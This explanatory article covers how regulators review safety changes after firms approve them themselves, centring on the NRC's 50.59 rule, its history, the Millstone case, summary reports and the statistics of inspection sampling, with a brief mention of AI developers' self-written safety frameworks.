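# After-the-fact regulatory oversight of safety changes that firms approve themselves

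## What it means to review a safety change after the firm has approved it

In after-the-fact review, a regulator or an auditor examines a firm's safety decision after the firm has acted on it. This happens in industries where the law lets a firm change a plant or a product on its own written finding that it needs no prior approval from the regulator. Such a change is called a self-approved change, and the firm's recorded decision on whether it had to ask for approval is called a change determination. US reactor operators have worked under a rule of this kind, 10 CFR 50.59, since 1962. American aircraft manufacturers have a related arrangement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers of the most capable AI models write and revise their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards they will apply. They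 too are now subject to filing duties and external audits.

### Why regulators leave some changes to the firm

A reactor's licence rests on its safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and analyses how it would withstand a set list of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, examines this report before it grants the licence. After that, the licensee keeps making changes, such as fitting new bearings to a pump, replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one, or adding a step to a procedure. *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, “Changes, tests and experiments”* (2016), by the agency's independent Office of the Inspector General, gives a 2015 NRC staff estimate that licensees put about 475 proposed changes per reactor through a first check each year, and that about 5 of those go on to a full analysis.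 If every one of those changes needed a licence amendment, the NRC would spend most of its effort on matters with no bearing on safety.

*Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual chapter for the NRC's inspectors, gives another reason besides workload. When the agency first licensed these plants, its reviewers sorted accidents into three broad bands: likely to happen more than once in the plant's life, likely to happen once, and unlikely to happen. They generally assumed that equipment would fail and did not estimate the probability. Because the original approval did not depend on precise probabilities, a change that alters one slightly does not undermine it.

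The NRC therefore requires prior approval only for changes that might disturb the basis of the licence. For other changes, the licensee applies a prescribed test, goes ahead if the change passes, and keeps a written record of how it reached that result. It accepts that inspectors may later review the change, disagree, and cite it for a violation.

Under this bargain, the licensee decides whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval, which is a narrower question than whether the change is safe. The rule used to call any change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The Commission dropped the phrase in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice of the rule's last major revision, because people had confused a finding about safety with a finding about the need for approval. A licensee must get approval before tightening certain design limits, even though this makes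 the plant more conservative, and a change that needs no approval can still be bad engineering.

### Deciding that no approval is needed, and granting the approval

"Self-approval" means different things in nuclear and aviation practice. Under 50.59, the licensee concludes that its change does not need approval, so nobody grants one. The NRC makes no finding about the change unless an inspector later selects it. Aviation still requires approval, but under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a unit of the manufacturer's own employees issue approvals and findings on the agency's behalf.

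An NRC inspector asks whether the licensee should have sought the agency's approval first. If so, the plant has been running in a condition the agency never accepted. An FAA reviewer starts from an approval already issued in the FAA's name, and has to ask whether the finding behind it was sound and whether the people who made it were free to refuse their employer.

### One determination, step by step

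The inspector general's auditors illustrate the nuclear procedure with a modest case. The licensee's staff at an unnamed plant proposed a flood outlet device to reduce a flood hazard.

The staff began with an applicability review, in which they ask whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. If it would, the licensee cannot use 50.59 and must apply for an amendment. They also ask whether another regulation already governs the change, as separate rules do for security and emergency plans. The staff found that 50.59 could apply to the flood device, because the device would affect how equipment for safely shutting down the reactor works, as described in the safety analysis report.

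The staff next did the shorter of the two checks, called screening. They put together a modification package and asked whether the change adversely affected a design function described in the safety analysis report. They concluded that the change did not need the longer evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the screening records and agreed.

The flood device affects safe-shutdown equipment, but it presumably screened out because the licensee judged that the effect was not adverse. According to the NRC's guidance for inspectors, a change can screen out if it has no effect or only good effects. A change with both good and bad effects cannot, however small the bad effect is, and the licensee must also do the evaluation if it cannot rule out an adverse effect. So if the device had drained water well but made some other component slightly less reliable, the staff should have gone on to the evaluation.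 The auditors do not reproduce the licensee's reasoning, so the case shows the order of the steps better than the difficulty of the judgement.

A change that does not screen out goes to evaluation, a written analysis against eight criteria. These stand in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. In plain words, the licensee must obtain an amendment before it acts if the change would do any of the following:

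1. make an accident that the safety analysis report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident already covered more than minimally worse;
4. do the same for the consequences of an equipment malfunction already covered;
5. open the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
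6. open the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment;
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the plant's design or safety analyses rest.

Each criterion stands alone. A licensee may not offset a likelier accident with a milder one.

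The NRC treats an increase in radiation dose as "minimal" if it is at most a tenth of the gap between the plant's present calculated dose and the regulatory limit. The new total must also normally stay within the guideline that the agency's reviewers apply to that accident. For one type of fuel-handling accident, the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid and the guideline is 75. A plant whose calculated dose rises from 50 to 70 rem may go ahead, since the rise of 20 is less than a tenth of 250. A plant whose dose rises from 25 to 65 rem must ask the NRC first, even though its final dose is lower, because the rise of 40 is more than a tenth of 275 and moves the plant further from what the NRC accepted.

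The criterion on methods closes a loophole. The NRC reasoned in 1999 that without it, a licensee could loosen its analysis, update the safety analysis report, and then find that a physical change passes the loosened version. In one of the agency's examples, engineers calculating earthquake stresses on piping assume damping of 2 percent where the report assumes 0.5 percent. The calculated stresses fall even though the pipes have not changed. The licensee has to ask for NRC approval unless the agency has already approved a method that allows the higher figure.

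In July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax the test in two ways. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). They could also make changes of method that previously needed the agency's review, if they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating methods and handling their uncertainties. If the Commission adopts the proposal, it will review more decisions only after the fact, or not at all.

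Finally, the licensee must keep a written record of why an evaluated change needed no amendment. Each "yes" or "no" answer to the criteria needs an explanation from which another knowledgeable reviewer could draw the same conclusion. NRC staff do not accept a checklist, although a short statement with references may be enough for a very simple change. A screened-out change also needs a documented basis, in proportion to the change's importance for safety.

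### Two mistakes to catch

A licensee can wrongly class a change as minor without any bad faith. For example, a safety analysis report may describe what a pump must deliver but never mention its bearings. An engineer assessing a change to the bearings may search the report for the word, find nothing, and screen the change out, even though the bearings help determine whether the pump performs as assumed in the report. The paperwork for such a mistake is thin and looks reasonable, so an inspector has to know enough about the plant to notice what the engineer left out. The NRC therefore tells its inspectors to verify that a change labelled "administrative" or "descriptive only" did not affect the design functions.

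The other mistake is to classify a change correctly but analyse it poorly. The licensee's staff recognise that the change needs an evaluation and carry one out, but they overlook an accident that the change affects or don't consider what would happen if the new part failed. The inspector has a full document and can check it point by point.

A licensee may correctly conclude that a change needs no amendment but be wrong about whether the equipment will work. An inspector who confirms only the classification will miss that error. The NRC's guidance on a parallel rule for spent-fuel storage explicitly treats the review of such changes as a purely regulatory assessment of whether the firm needed approval. The licensee should already have established through ordinary engineering work that the change is safe and effective.

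### Records, summaries, samples and enforcement

After-the-fact review in the nuclear industry rests on four elements: the licensee's records, its periodic summaries to the regulator, the inspectors' samples, and enforcement.

Records are the only element of after-the-fact oversight that should cover every determination, including the great majority that end at screening. They also preserve what the licensee's staff believed when they decided, which matters because it is easy to justify a change once it has turned out well. But the records stay with the licensee until an inspector asks for them, and they include only the effects that somebody thought of.

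Licensees must send the NRC a periodic summary at least every 24 months. It briefly describes each evaluated change and summarises the evaluation. A reader can use it to compare plants or see how changes to one system accumulate, which is hard to do from single files. The summary omits screened-out changes, which NRC staff estimated in 2015 make up roughly 99 of every 100 changes that licensees screen. A reader may therefore be able to spot a bad analysis if the summary is detailed enough, but cannot spot a change that the licensee wrongly screened out.

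The NRC depends on inspection to catch that mistake. Its inspectors sample screenings, evaluations and the modifications themselves, and this is when someone outside the company tests its reasoning against the plant. They can also find what the NRC calls "de facto" changes, where the plant as built differs from its description in the safety analysis report and nobody evaluated the difference. The Commission conceded in 1999 that a licensee cannot get prior approval for a change that has already happened, so the NRC instead approves how the licensee resolves the discrepancy, before the licensee closes the matter. Because inspectors review only a sample, they leave most determinations unread.

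Enforcement shows which failures the regulator considers serious, though it adds no facts about a particular pump or valve. A list of violations over several years can show whether a licensee's errors are isolated or habitual. Enforcement also gives the licensee a reason to do the rest of the process properly. The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists failing to perform a 50.59 analysis and failing to obtain a necessary approval among the violations the agency can pursue because they impede its regulatory work.

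None of the four would be very effective by itself. Inspectors draw their samples largely from the licensee's records, so poor documentation of screenings also weakens the inspection. Summaries can help inspectors choose which evaluations to examine closely, but only an inspection can establish whether a summary is fair. If a licensee did not risk being cited for a violation, it would lose little by keeping sparse records.

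All of them also assume that the firm and the regulator understand the test the same way. When the NRC announced the 1999 revision, it said the old wording had caused problems because its staff and the industry interpreted it differently. The revision added new definitions, but the difficulty continued. In 2016 the inspector general's auditors met an inspector with more than ten years' experience who had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what "more than a minimal increase" meant.

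## Records and periodic reports in US nuclear regulation, 1962 to 1999

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted 50.59 in 1962 and changed some of its criteria in 1968. Until 1974, a licensee whose change needed approval could get either a licence amendment or a separate "authorization". The agency then dropped the authorization, so every approval since has been an amendment, which gives the public an opportunity to take part.

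The version of 10 CFR 50.59 in force until 1999 required approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already analysed "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if the change reduced the margin of safety behind a technical specification. The first two grounds compare the changed plant with its safety analysis report, so they are a poor test when the report is out of date. Yet licensees worked under 50.59 for eighteen years before a general duty to update that report took effect. The updating rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), still sets its first deadline relative to 22 July 1980 (eCFR, *Maintenance of records, making of reports*).

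Guidance on how to apply the test came later, in 1989, when the industry issued a manual called NSAC-125. Many licensees based their procedures on it and used it to make change determinations for most of the 1990s. The agency's staff thought the manual's method was generally sound and found that evaluations improved once licensees used it. But they would not endorse it, because on some points it allowed more than the rule did, as they explained to the Commissioners in NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997).

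### What the licensee keeps and what it sends

Paragraph (d) of 50.59 requires licensees to keep written evaluations and send summary reports, and it sets how long they must keep each kind of record. A licensee must keep records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, or until a renewed licence ends if that is later. It may discard records of procedure changes, tests and experiments after five years. In the parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, the Commission explained that records other than those of facility changes matter less after five years. Most US reactors already run beyond forty years under renewed licences, according to Nuclear News, so a licensee may still have to produce the evaluation of a pump replaced in the 1980s. An inspector who questions a procedure rewritten six years ago may find that the licensee has lawfully discarded the evaluation.

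The duty in paragraph (d) is also limited to changes "made pursuant to paragraph (c)". In its 1999 notice of the revised rule, the Commission explained that this phrase covers only changes that require evaluation against the criteria, not changes that a licensee has screened out. The expectation that licensees document their screenings comes from guidance and their own procedures, and paragraph (d) sets no period for keeping that documentation.

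| Document | Where the duty stands | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a change to the plant | 50.59(d) | Licensee keeps it until the licence, or any renewed licence, ends |
| Evaluation of a procedure change, test or experiment | 50.59(d) | Licensee keeps it for five years |
| Summary report | 50.59(d) | Licensee sends it to the NRC at least every 24 months |
| Updated safety analysis report | 50.71(e) | Licensee sends revisions to the NRC at least every 24 months and keeps the report until the licence ends |
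| Record of a screening | Guidance, outside 50.59(d) | Licensee holds it on site |

The Commission left most records with the firms. During the same rulemaking, a petitioner, Fawn Shillinglaw, asked it to make the procedures for unloading spent-fuel casks public. The Commission refused, explaining that the NRC did not hold those procedures and that its inspectors generally did not take copies away even when they read them on site. It said that making licensees submit all such working documents, with every revision, would create a huge paperwork burden with no matching gain in safety. A commenter went further and suggested that the NRC approve every evaluation under the spent-fuel rule and put each one in its public document room. The Commission set this aside as a broad policy question beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

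The spent-fuel rule requires quicker disclosure between firms than to the NRC. A company that changes a storage cask must send the record of the change to the cask's certificate holder within 60 days. A certificate holder that makes a change must send the record to the companies using its cask by the same deadline. These firms need the information to keep their own analyses correct. The NRC receives only a summary and may wait two years for it.

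### What an entry in a summary report contains

NRC's *10CFR50.59 Annual Rept of Changes,Tests & Experiments* (2024) is typical of such reports. It is a licensee's report that covers changes since October 1997, though the agency's public library dates it by its release in 2024. According to the library's catalogue entry, the report briefly describes each change to the facility and summarizes the safety evaluation behind it. Paragraph (d) requires no more than that, and it sets no minimum length and does not require figures or attached calculations.

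The usefulness of an entry can depend heavily on how it is drafted, as an invented example shows. Suppose a licensee fits new filters in the building where it handles fuel. They catch slightly less radioactive iodine than the old ones, and the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident rises from 50 to 70 rem. As in the earlier dose example, this change needs no amendment. A helpful entry would name the filters, give both doses and the limit of 300 rem, and state the conclusion. A reader at NRC headquarters could redo the subtraction in a minute. A poor entry would report only that the licensee had replaced filters and that the increase in consequences was no more than minimal. That entry also describes the change and summarises the evaluation, but it gives the reader no figures to check.

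Even the helpful entry omits most of what an engineer would want to see. It does not show how the licensee calculated 70 rem, what air flow the licensee assumed, or whether the filters had been tested at that flow. It also would not normally list equipment that the staff considered and ruled out, such as a fan that now has to work against a different resistance, so the reader usually cannot tell whether the staff overlooked the fan. To learn any of this, the reader has to ask for the full evaluation or send an inspector to the plant.

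A reader who compares several reports from one plant may still notice that the licensee's summaries always answer one of the criteria with the same sentence. The reports are also public, and in 1999 the Commission described them as the way the public learns of changes that did not need approval.

### Ten entries and 940 screened-out changes

Staff estimates from 2015, published in an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, indicate how few of a licensee's decisions reach the summary report. A reactor with 475 screenings and 5 evaluations a year will have about 950 screenings and 10 evaluations in a 24-month reporting period, so its report will have about 10 entries. Only the licensee's own screening records will cover the other 940 changes.

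| | Screenings | Evaluations | Changes ending at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, one year | 475 | 5 | 470 |
| One reactor, 24 months | 950 | 10 | 940 |
| All US reactors, one year | about 48,500 | about 500 | about 48,000 |

The bottom row follows from the staff's combined total of about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, which implies a little over a hundred reactors. These figures are rounded estimates and exclude changes that licensees dealt with at the applicability review, before any screening.

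The staff also estimated that the 50.59 criteria alone lead to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. At a site with a single reactor, that is one amendment for about 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations. Three explanations fit this low number. Almost all plant changes may really be minor. Licensees may also redesign or abandon a change once they see that it would need approval, which would be a good result. Or they may sometimes wrongly conclude that a change does not need approval.

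The summary report does not help to tell them apart, because a change that was wrongly screened out has no evaluation to summarise. The report omits that change but is still complete and accurate under the rule.

The estimates include no error rate, but if licensees got one screen-out in a hundred wrong, each reactor would build up nine or ten wrongly screened changes in a reporting period, about as many as its report has entries. Even a perfect check of every entry would find none of them, because the report leaves out changes that were screened out.

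### Keeping the safety analysis report up to date

The licensee also sends revisions of the safety analysis report to the NRC. Under 50.71(e), a reactor licensee files them every year or within six months of each refuelling outage, with no more than 24 months between filings. It sends replacement pages, marks each altered passage, usually with a bold line in the margin, and dates the change. The filing must include the effects of all changes to the plant or procedures described in the report, and of all analyses done for amendments, for 50.59 evaluations or at the NRC's request. An authorised officer of the company certifies that the filing is accurate. The licensee must also identify any 50.59 changes not already submitted.

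These revisions can reveal some screened-out changes. If the report describes a valve as motor-operated and the licensee replaces it with an air-operated one, the licensee has to update the description, whether or not anyone wrote an evaluation. A reader of the marked page would see the new valve and could ask why it was changed, but would not find the licensee's reasons for thinking the effect harmless. If the change concerns something the report never described, such as the pump bearings mentioned earlier, the text may stay the same.

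The revisions also lag behind the changes they report, because each has to be current only to a date six months before filing. A change made the day after that date can wait for the next filing, which may come 24 months later, so it may first appear in the report about 30 months after the licensee made it. To account for this delay in later determinations, the Commission requires a licensee evaluating a new change to treat the safety analysis report as already containing the results of evaluations and amendment analyses done since the last filing. Otherwise, two changes to one system in the same year could each pass when compared with a description that omitted the other.

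An up-to-date baseline matters because 50.59 applies only to what the safety analysis report covers. If a licensee adds a backup pump to meet a new NRC requirement but never writes it into the report, staff who later remove or alter the pump will not find it there and may see no reason to apply the 50.59 test. Each omission therefore removes part of the plant from the rule's coverage. In the mid-1990s the NRC found that such omissions had been occurring for years.

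### Millstone

Millstone is a nuclear station in Connecticut, then owned by Northeast Utilities. When operators refuel a reactor, they move used fuel into a pool of water, which has to carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The safety analysis for Millstone Unit 1 treated moving about a third of the core as the normal case, but the operators had routinely moved the whole core, which puts much more heat into the pool. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, challenged the practice inside the company and in August 1995 petitioned the NRC to act.

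The agency accepted that Unit 1 had been refuelling outside its design basis, and the case quickly raised questions about the change rule in general. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, wrote to the agency's senior manager in October and again in November 1995, questioning the rules that let licensees make changes without approval. The staff began reviewing the whole 50.59 process. In September 1996 a lessons-learned group sent the Commission its assessment of the NRC's own programmes in light of Millstone. In December 1997, more than two years after the petition, the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $2.1 million against the company for violations at the station.

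A summary report would have been unlikely to reveal a problem like this one, because when working practice departs from the safety analysis report and nobody treats the difference as a change, there is no determination to summarise. At Millstone, an employee raised the warning after comparing what the operators did with what the analysis assumed.

The reviews that followed traced everyday difficulties with 50.59 to its unclear wording. In a finding more damaging to the agency, the NRC staff conceded that 50.71(e) had been "neither implemented nor enforced" in a way that got the effects of all new analyses into safety analysis reports. Licensees had modified plants in response to new requirements and safety issues, but may never have recorded those modifications in the reports. Later changes to the same equipment could then escape 50.59, as the backup pump does. The NRC shared the blame because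 it had received the updates since the early 1980s without insisting that they be complete.

The staff did not think the arrangement as a whole had failed. They wrote that in more than thirty years they had found problems with only a small part of what licensees evaluate under the rule, and that the rule had preserved safety margins where licensees applied it properly. This is reassuring about the changes that licensees evaluated, but it is weaker evidence about changes that went unevaluated because the baseline was incomplete or because nobody noticed a departure from it.

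After special team inspections at Millstone, Haddam Neck (another Connecticut plant) and Maine Yankee, the NRC wrote to every power plant licensee. According to an NRC staff paper (1997), the agency asked how each company controlled its design and configuration, how it found and corrected problems, and why it believed that its plants and procedures matched their design bases. To address doubts about its paper records, the agency also sent teams to compare the records with the plants. The teams combined NRC engineers with specialists from two engineering firms, Stone & Webster and Sargent & Lundy. They had visited three plants by the time of the paper, and the NRC planned more such inspections over the next two years.

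The staff also proposed stricter guidance on departures that a licensee discovers in its own plant. If the licensee repaired the fault at the first suitable opportunity, ordinary corrective-action rules would be enough. If it passed up such an opportunity, for example an outage long enough for the work, the staff would treat the delay as a decision to change the plant, and the licensee would have to make a 50.59 determination promptly. If the determination showed the condition needed approval, the reactor could normally keep running, provided the necessary equipment worked and the licensee applied for an amendment within days. Once shut down, though, the reactor could not start again until the licensee had corrected the fault or the NRC had approved it.

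Another proposal concerned removing material from safety analysis reports. Some licensees wanted to remove what they considered unimportant or too detailed, and no rule or guidance governed this. The staff's position was that a licensee could remove material only if a change to the plant or its procedures had made it out of date. The concern is understandable, because 50.59 tends not to cover what is no longer in the report.

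### The dispute over small changes

Tighter enforcement of the old wording would also have caused a problem, because the staff read "may be increased" literally. Mere uncertainty about whether an accident had become more likely was enough to require approval. The staff interpreted the wording on consequences the same way, so a change that raised a calculated dose from 50 to 51 rem would have needed an amendment even with a limit of 300 rem. The industry's manual allowed licensees to go ahead without approval in some such cases. The staff replied that this broke the rule and that licensees who followed the manual could face enforcement action.

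The staff had the better reading of the text, but the industry had a reasonable objection to its consequences. The staff acknowledged that the process could be burdensome for changes of "little true safety significance" and raised the possibility of allowing negligible increases without review. That would require changing the rule, which they thought would take three to five staff-years of unbudgeted work.

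The Commission proposed a new rule in October 1998 and received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, 35 of them utilities with power reactors. Forty commenters endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. A few thought the rule did not need changing and that the NRC should instead endorse the institute's revised version of the old manual. The staff summarised the comments and recommended final wording in NRC's *Plans for Final Rule* (1999).

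The best-known complaint, that the rule would cover trivial changes, was about the new draft. The Commission had proposed a definition of "change" that included any addition to the plant or procedures as described in the safety analysis report. Commenters agreed that additions should count, but warned that without some qualification even trivial ones would need a full evaluation. The Commission conceded, and under the final definition a modification, addition or removal is a change only if it affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

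That definition gave screening a firm legal basis. The Commission explained that licensees could now set aside changes that by their nature could never meet the criteria, which would reduce the burden of review. The Commission also replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", and "may be created" with "would create". A rise from 50 to 51 rem no longer needed approval. The NRC said it would not issue citations for past changes that had broken the old rule but would satisfy the new one, though it would note them in inspection reports.

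In return for allowing minimal increases, the Commission had wanted NRC staff to be able to track their combined effect, because a plant could make many small changes. It therefore proposed that licensees describe how each change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the safety margins when they updated the safety analysis report. Many commenters objected that this was burdensome and unnecessary for increases that were minimal by definition. They also feared having to put numbers on changes in likelihood that their engineers had judged only in words. The Commission agreed that the burden was not justified, given the specific criteria it had adopted and the existing duty to update the report, and dropped the proposal.

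Accumulated increases in radiation dose are still limited, because the new total must normally stay within the reviewers' guideline. Increases in the likelihood of failure are harder to track. If engineers judge that each of five successive changes to a cooling system makes failure no more than minimally more likely, the summary reports will contain five such statements but no estimate of the combined increase. A reader can suspect that the combined increase is more than minimal but cannot show it from the reports.

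The 1999 revision also set a uniform reporting interval of 24 months, though licensees could report more often. Licensees had previously reported every year, with each update of the safety analysis report, or at some other interval set in their licence, and the Commission saw no need for this variety. It estimated the paperwork at an average of 2,900 hours per response, down from 3,100 in the proposal, mainly because it had removed some requirements.

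Several commenters asked for a lighter form of approval, such as a letter, for changes that met the criteria but did not alter the licence directly. The Commission refused to return to anything like the pre-1974 authorization, reasoning that amendments gave the public a chance to take part and that the summary reports kept the public informed of changes that needed no approval. It thus relied on the reports for accountability in the same revision that let licensees make more changes without approval. Seventeen years later, NRC staff stopped reviewing the reports, though licensees still had to submit them.

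The Commission did not extend the more flexible test to every nuclear facility. The operator of the country's gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, asked for it and argued that the way firms evaluate changes should not depend on how detailed their safety reports are. The Commission disagreed. It concluded that a firm can control its own changes successfully only if it knows the design basis of the equipment it is changing, and the design basis of those plants was poorly documented and understood.

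## Inspection samples and penalties under the NRC's system of 2000

A year after the NRC let licensees make more changes without approval, it changed how it supervises power reactors. Under the new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, licensees report numerical indicators of plant performance, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors examine what the indicators do not measure. No indicator shows whether a licensee classifies its changes correctly, so the NRC has to learn this from inspections. The NRC also made permanent the enforcement rules it had tried in a pilot study of the new system, and in the same revision it changed its examples of violations involving changes, tests and experiments at operating reactors.

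### How inspectors chose files and what they checked

NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, or Experiments* (2006) contains procedure 71111.02, the earlier of two procedures for inspecting change determinations. Under it, engineering specialists reviewed a sample of determinations at each site every two years. The minimum sample size depended on the number of reactors.

| Site | Evaluations | Screenings and applicability reviews | Minimum total | Estimated hours |
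|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 to 33 |
| Two reactors | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 to 41 |
| Three reactors | 7 | 14 | 21 | 35 to 46 |

Two thirds of the sample therefore consisted of changes that the licensee had decided not to evaluate. The sample still favoured evaluations heavily. If the staff's 2015 estimates also held in earlier years, a site with two reactors would have completed about 20 evaluations and 1,900 screenings between inspections. Inspectors had to read 6 of the evaluations but only 12 of the screenings, so they were nearly fifty times as likely to read any given evaluation as any given screening. This makes some sense, because evaluated changes are the ones with a recognised adverse effect, but any change that was wrongly screened out is among the 1,900 screenings.

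Inspectors started from the licensee's own list of completed evaluations. They chose items by risk and spread them over three areas of safety: the events that can start an accident, the systems that limit it, and the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The NRC's examples across these areas included a test that cuts off the normal water source to the emergency service water pumps, a reduction in a cooling pump's flow below the figure in the safety analysis report, and a containment valve that now closes more slowly than the report assumes.

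For each evaluation, the inspector checked that the licensee had been right to go ahead without an amendment and had resolved any safety issues the change raised. For each change without an evaluation, the inspector checked that the licensee had been right not to write one, and could ask for calculations if the file was not enough. Inspectors also checked that the licensee was finding its own 50.59 mistakes and entering them in its corrective action programme, the plant's internal system for logging problems and tracking their repair. They followed a sample of these mistakes to see whether the licensee had fixed them.

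In 2008 the NRC merged this procedure with its inspection of permanent plant modifications to form a new one, 71111.17T, and lengthened the interval between inspections from two years to three. The version that took effect in January 2017, NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), moved plant modifications to a different inspection. It set a range of 18 to 37 determinations per inspection and estimated the work at 86 to 106 hours. The minimum of 18 no longer rose with the number of reactors, so for a site with three reactors the required minimum had fallen from an average of ten or eleven determinations a year to six. But an inspector who read only the minimum at a two-reactor site had nearly five hours per determination under the new estimate, up from less than two under the 2006 estimate.

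The 2016 version also gave more advice on choosing the sample. Inspectors were to ask for suggestions from the resident inspectors, who work at the plant, and from the NRC project manager who handles its licence, then select changes by safety significance, risk and complexity. They were to consider 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screenings or applicability reviews, if enough were available. The NRC warned that a licensee's list does not necessarily show how complex a change is, so inspectors were to request the documents behind a larger number of changes before the visit, skim them, and keep the complex ones. The NRC had never reviewed or endorsed the industry's user's guide to its own 50.59 manual, and inspectors were not to judge compliance by that guide.

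Resident inspectors also inspect some temporary or permanent modifications at their plant each year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, and may come across a bad determination that way.

### What the inspections found from 2013 to 2017

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) reviews the results of procedure 71111.17T. A "finding" in these figures is a shortcoming in the licensee's performance that inspectors judged more than minor.

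| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items inspected | 797 | 658 | 680 | 780 | 461 |
| Findings | 22 | 11 | 29 | 26 | 6 |
| Findings per 100 items | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Inspection hours | 4,879 | 3,927 | 4,362 | 4,559 | 2,022 |
| Hours per item | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Over the five years, inspectors examined 3,376 items and made 94 findings, or one for every 36 items. None rated higher than the lowest formal grade on either of the NRC's two scales of seriousness.

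These figures do not measure the share of all change determinations that are wrong. Until the end of 2016, the items included plant modifications as well as 50.59 determinations, and the NRC's table does not separate them. Inspectors also chose items for their risk and complexity, so the rate is probably higher than for ordinary changes. However, the count leaves out minor violations and any errors the inspectors missed. Only the 2017 column covers 50.59 alone. Inspectors reviewed 461 items that year, or about one in a hundred of the roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations done across the industry each year.

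The drop in 2017 worried the NRC's reviewers. The revision had cut the inspection from two weeks to one, and representatives of two regional offices attributed the drop to the lost time and told headquarters that it was difficult to inspect effectively in a week. At the average rate of the previous four years, 461 items would have produced about 14 findings, and chance alone would seldom reduce that to 6. But the revision also changed the mix of items inspected. If plant modifications had been producing most of the earlier findings, the number would have fallen even with two weeks of inspection.

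Differences between the NRC's four regions only partly support the explanation that inspectors find more when they spend longer on each item. In 2017 Region II spent the longest, 5.9 hours per item, and made 4.2 findings per 100 items, while the other three regions each made fewer than one. In 2013, however, Region IV made 4.9 findings per 100 items at 4.1 hours per item, while Region II made 2.6 at 9.5 hours. Something besides time affected the results, perhaps the choice of items or the inspectors' experience. The reduction had also met resistance inside the agency. The procedure's revision history records a formal staff dissent from the proposed changes, and the NRC issued the procedure without altering it further.

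### What a sample of 18 can reveal

At 475 screenings per reactor a year, a site with two reactors performs 2,850 screenings in the three years between inspections. If 1% of them were wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration, the licensee would have screened out 28 or 29 changes that it should not have.

If 1% of screenings are wrong, an inspector who samples 18 at random has about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99^18) of finding at least one error. This is a high estimate, because it assumes that the inspector recognises every error and spends the whole sample on screenings. If 6 of the 18 are evaluations, the chance of finding a wrong screening falls to 11%.

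If 1% of screenings contain an error, an inspector would need to review about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error (solving 0.99^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 298). At the 4.4 hours per item that inspectors averaged in 2017, reviewing 300 screenings would take 1,320 hours at a single site. The NRC spent 2,022 hours on the inspection procedure that year at all the sites it visited.

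A small sample does better when errors are common:

| Share of screenings that are wrong | Sample of 18 | Sample of 37 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 31% | 95% |
| 5% | 60% | 85% | over 99% |
| 10% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

The NRC's minimum sample is therefore a reasonable way to detect a breakdown in a licensee's process, but it can easily miss occasional mistakes. A sample with no errors also doesn't rule out a high error rate. If 15% of a site's 2,850 screenings were wrong (more than 400), a random sample of 18 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

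Finding any one error is also much easier than finding a particular one. One of the 2,850 screenings may involve a change that would seriously weaken the plant in an accident. A random sample of 18 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has only about an 11% chance. The chance does not build up over the years, because under the 2016 procedure each inspection covers changes made since the previous one. A wrongly screened change that escapes its first inspection will normally not come up for selection again, although the altered equipment may stay in the plant for decades.

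### Choosing by risk, and an experiment in Gujarat

NRC inspectors do not draw files at random, which can greatly change what they find. Suppose that 150 of the site's 2,850 screenings concern complex changes to important equipment, and that 15 of the site's wrong screenings are among them, an error rate of 10%. An inspector who takes all 18 files from this group has an 85% chance of finding at least one error, five times the chance from a random draw. Errors in this group are also likely to matter more.

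The inspector therefore ignores the other 2,700 screenings, which contain the remaining 13 or so errors. That is a good tradeoff if those changes really are simple. But a wrong screening, like the one for the pump bearings, tends to make a change look simple, and an inspector who sorts by apparent complexity may set it aside for the same reason the engineer did. The NRC tells inspectors to read the underlying documents before choosing, which helps with misleading titles but less with files that omit the effect in question.

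Inspectors also cannot estimate the error rate for a whole site from a sample of its riskiest files. If they find errors in 3% of those files, the rate among the rest could be 2% or 0.2%. They would need a large random sample to find out.

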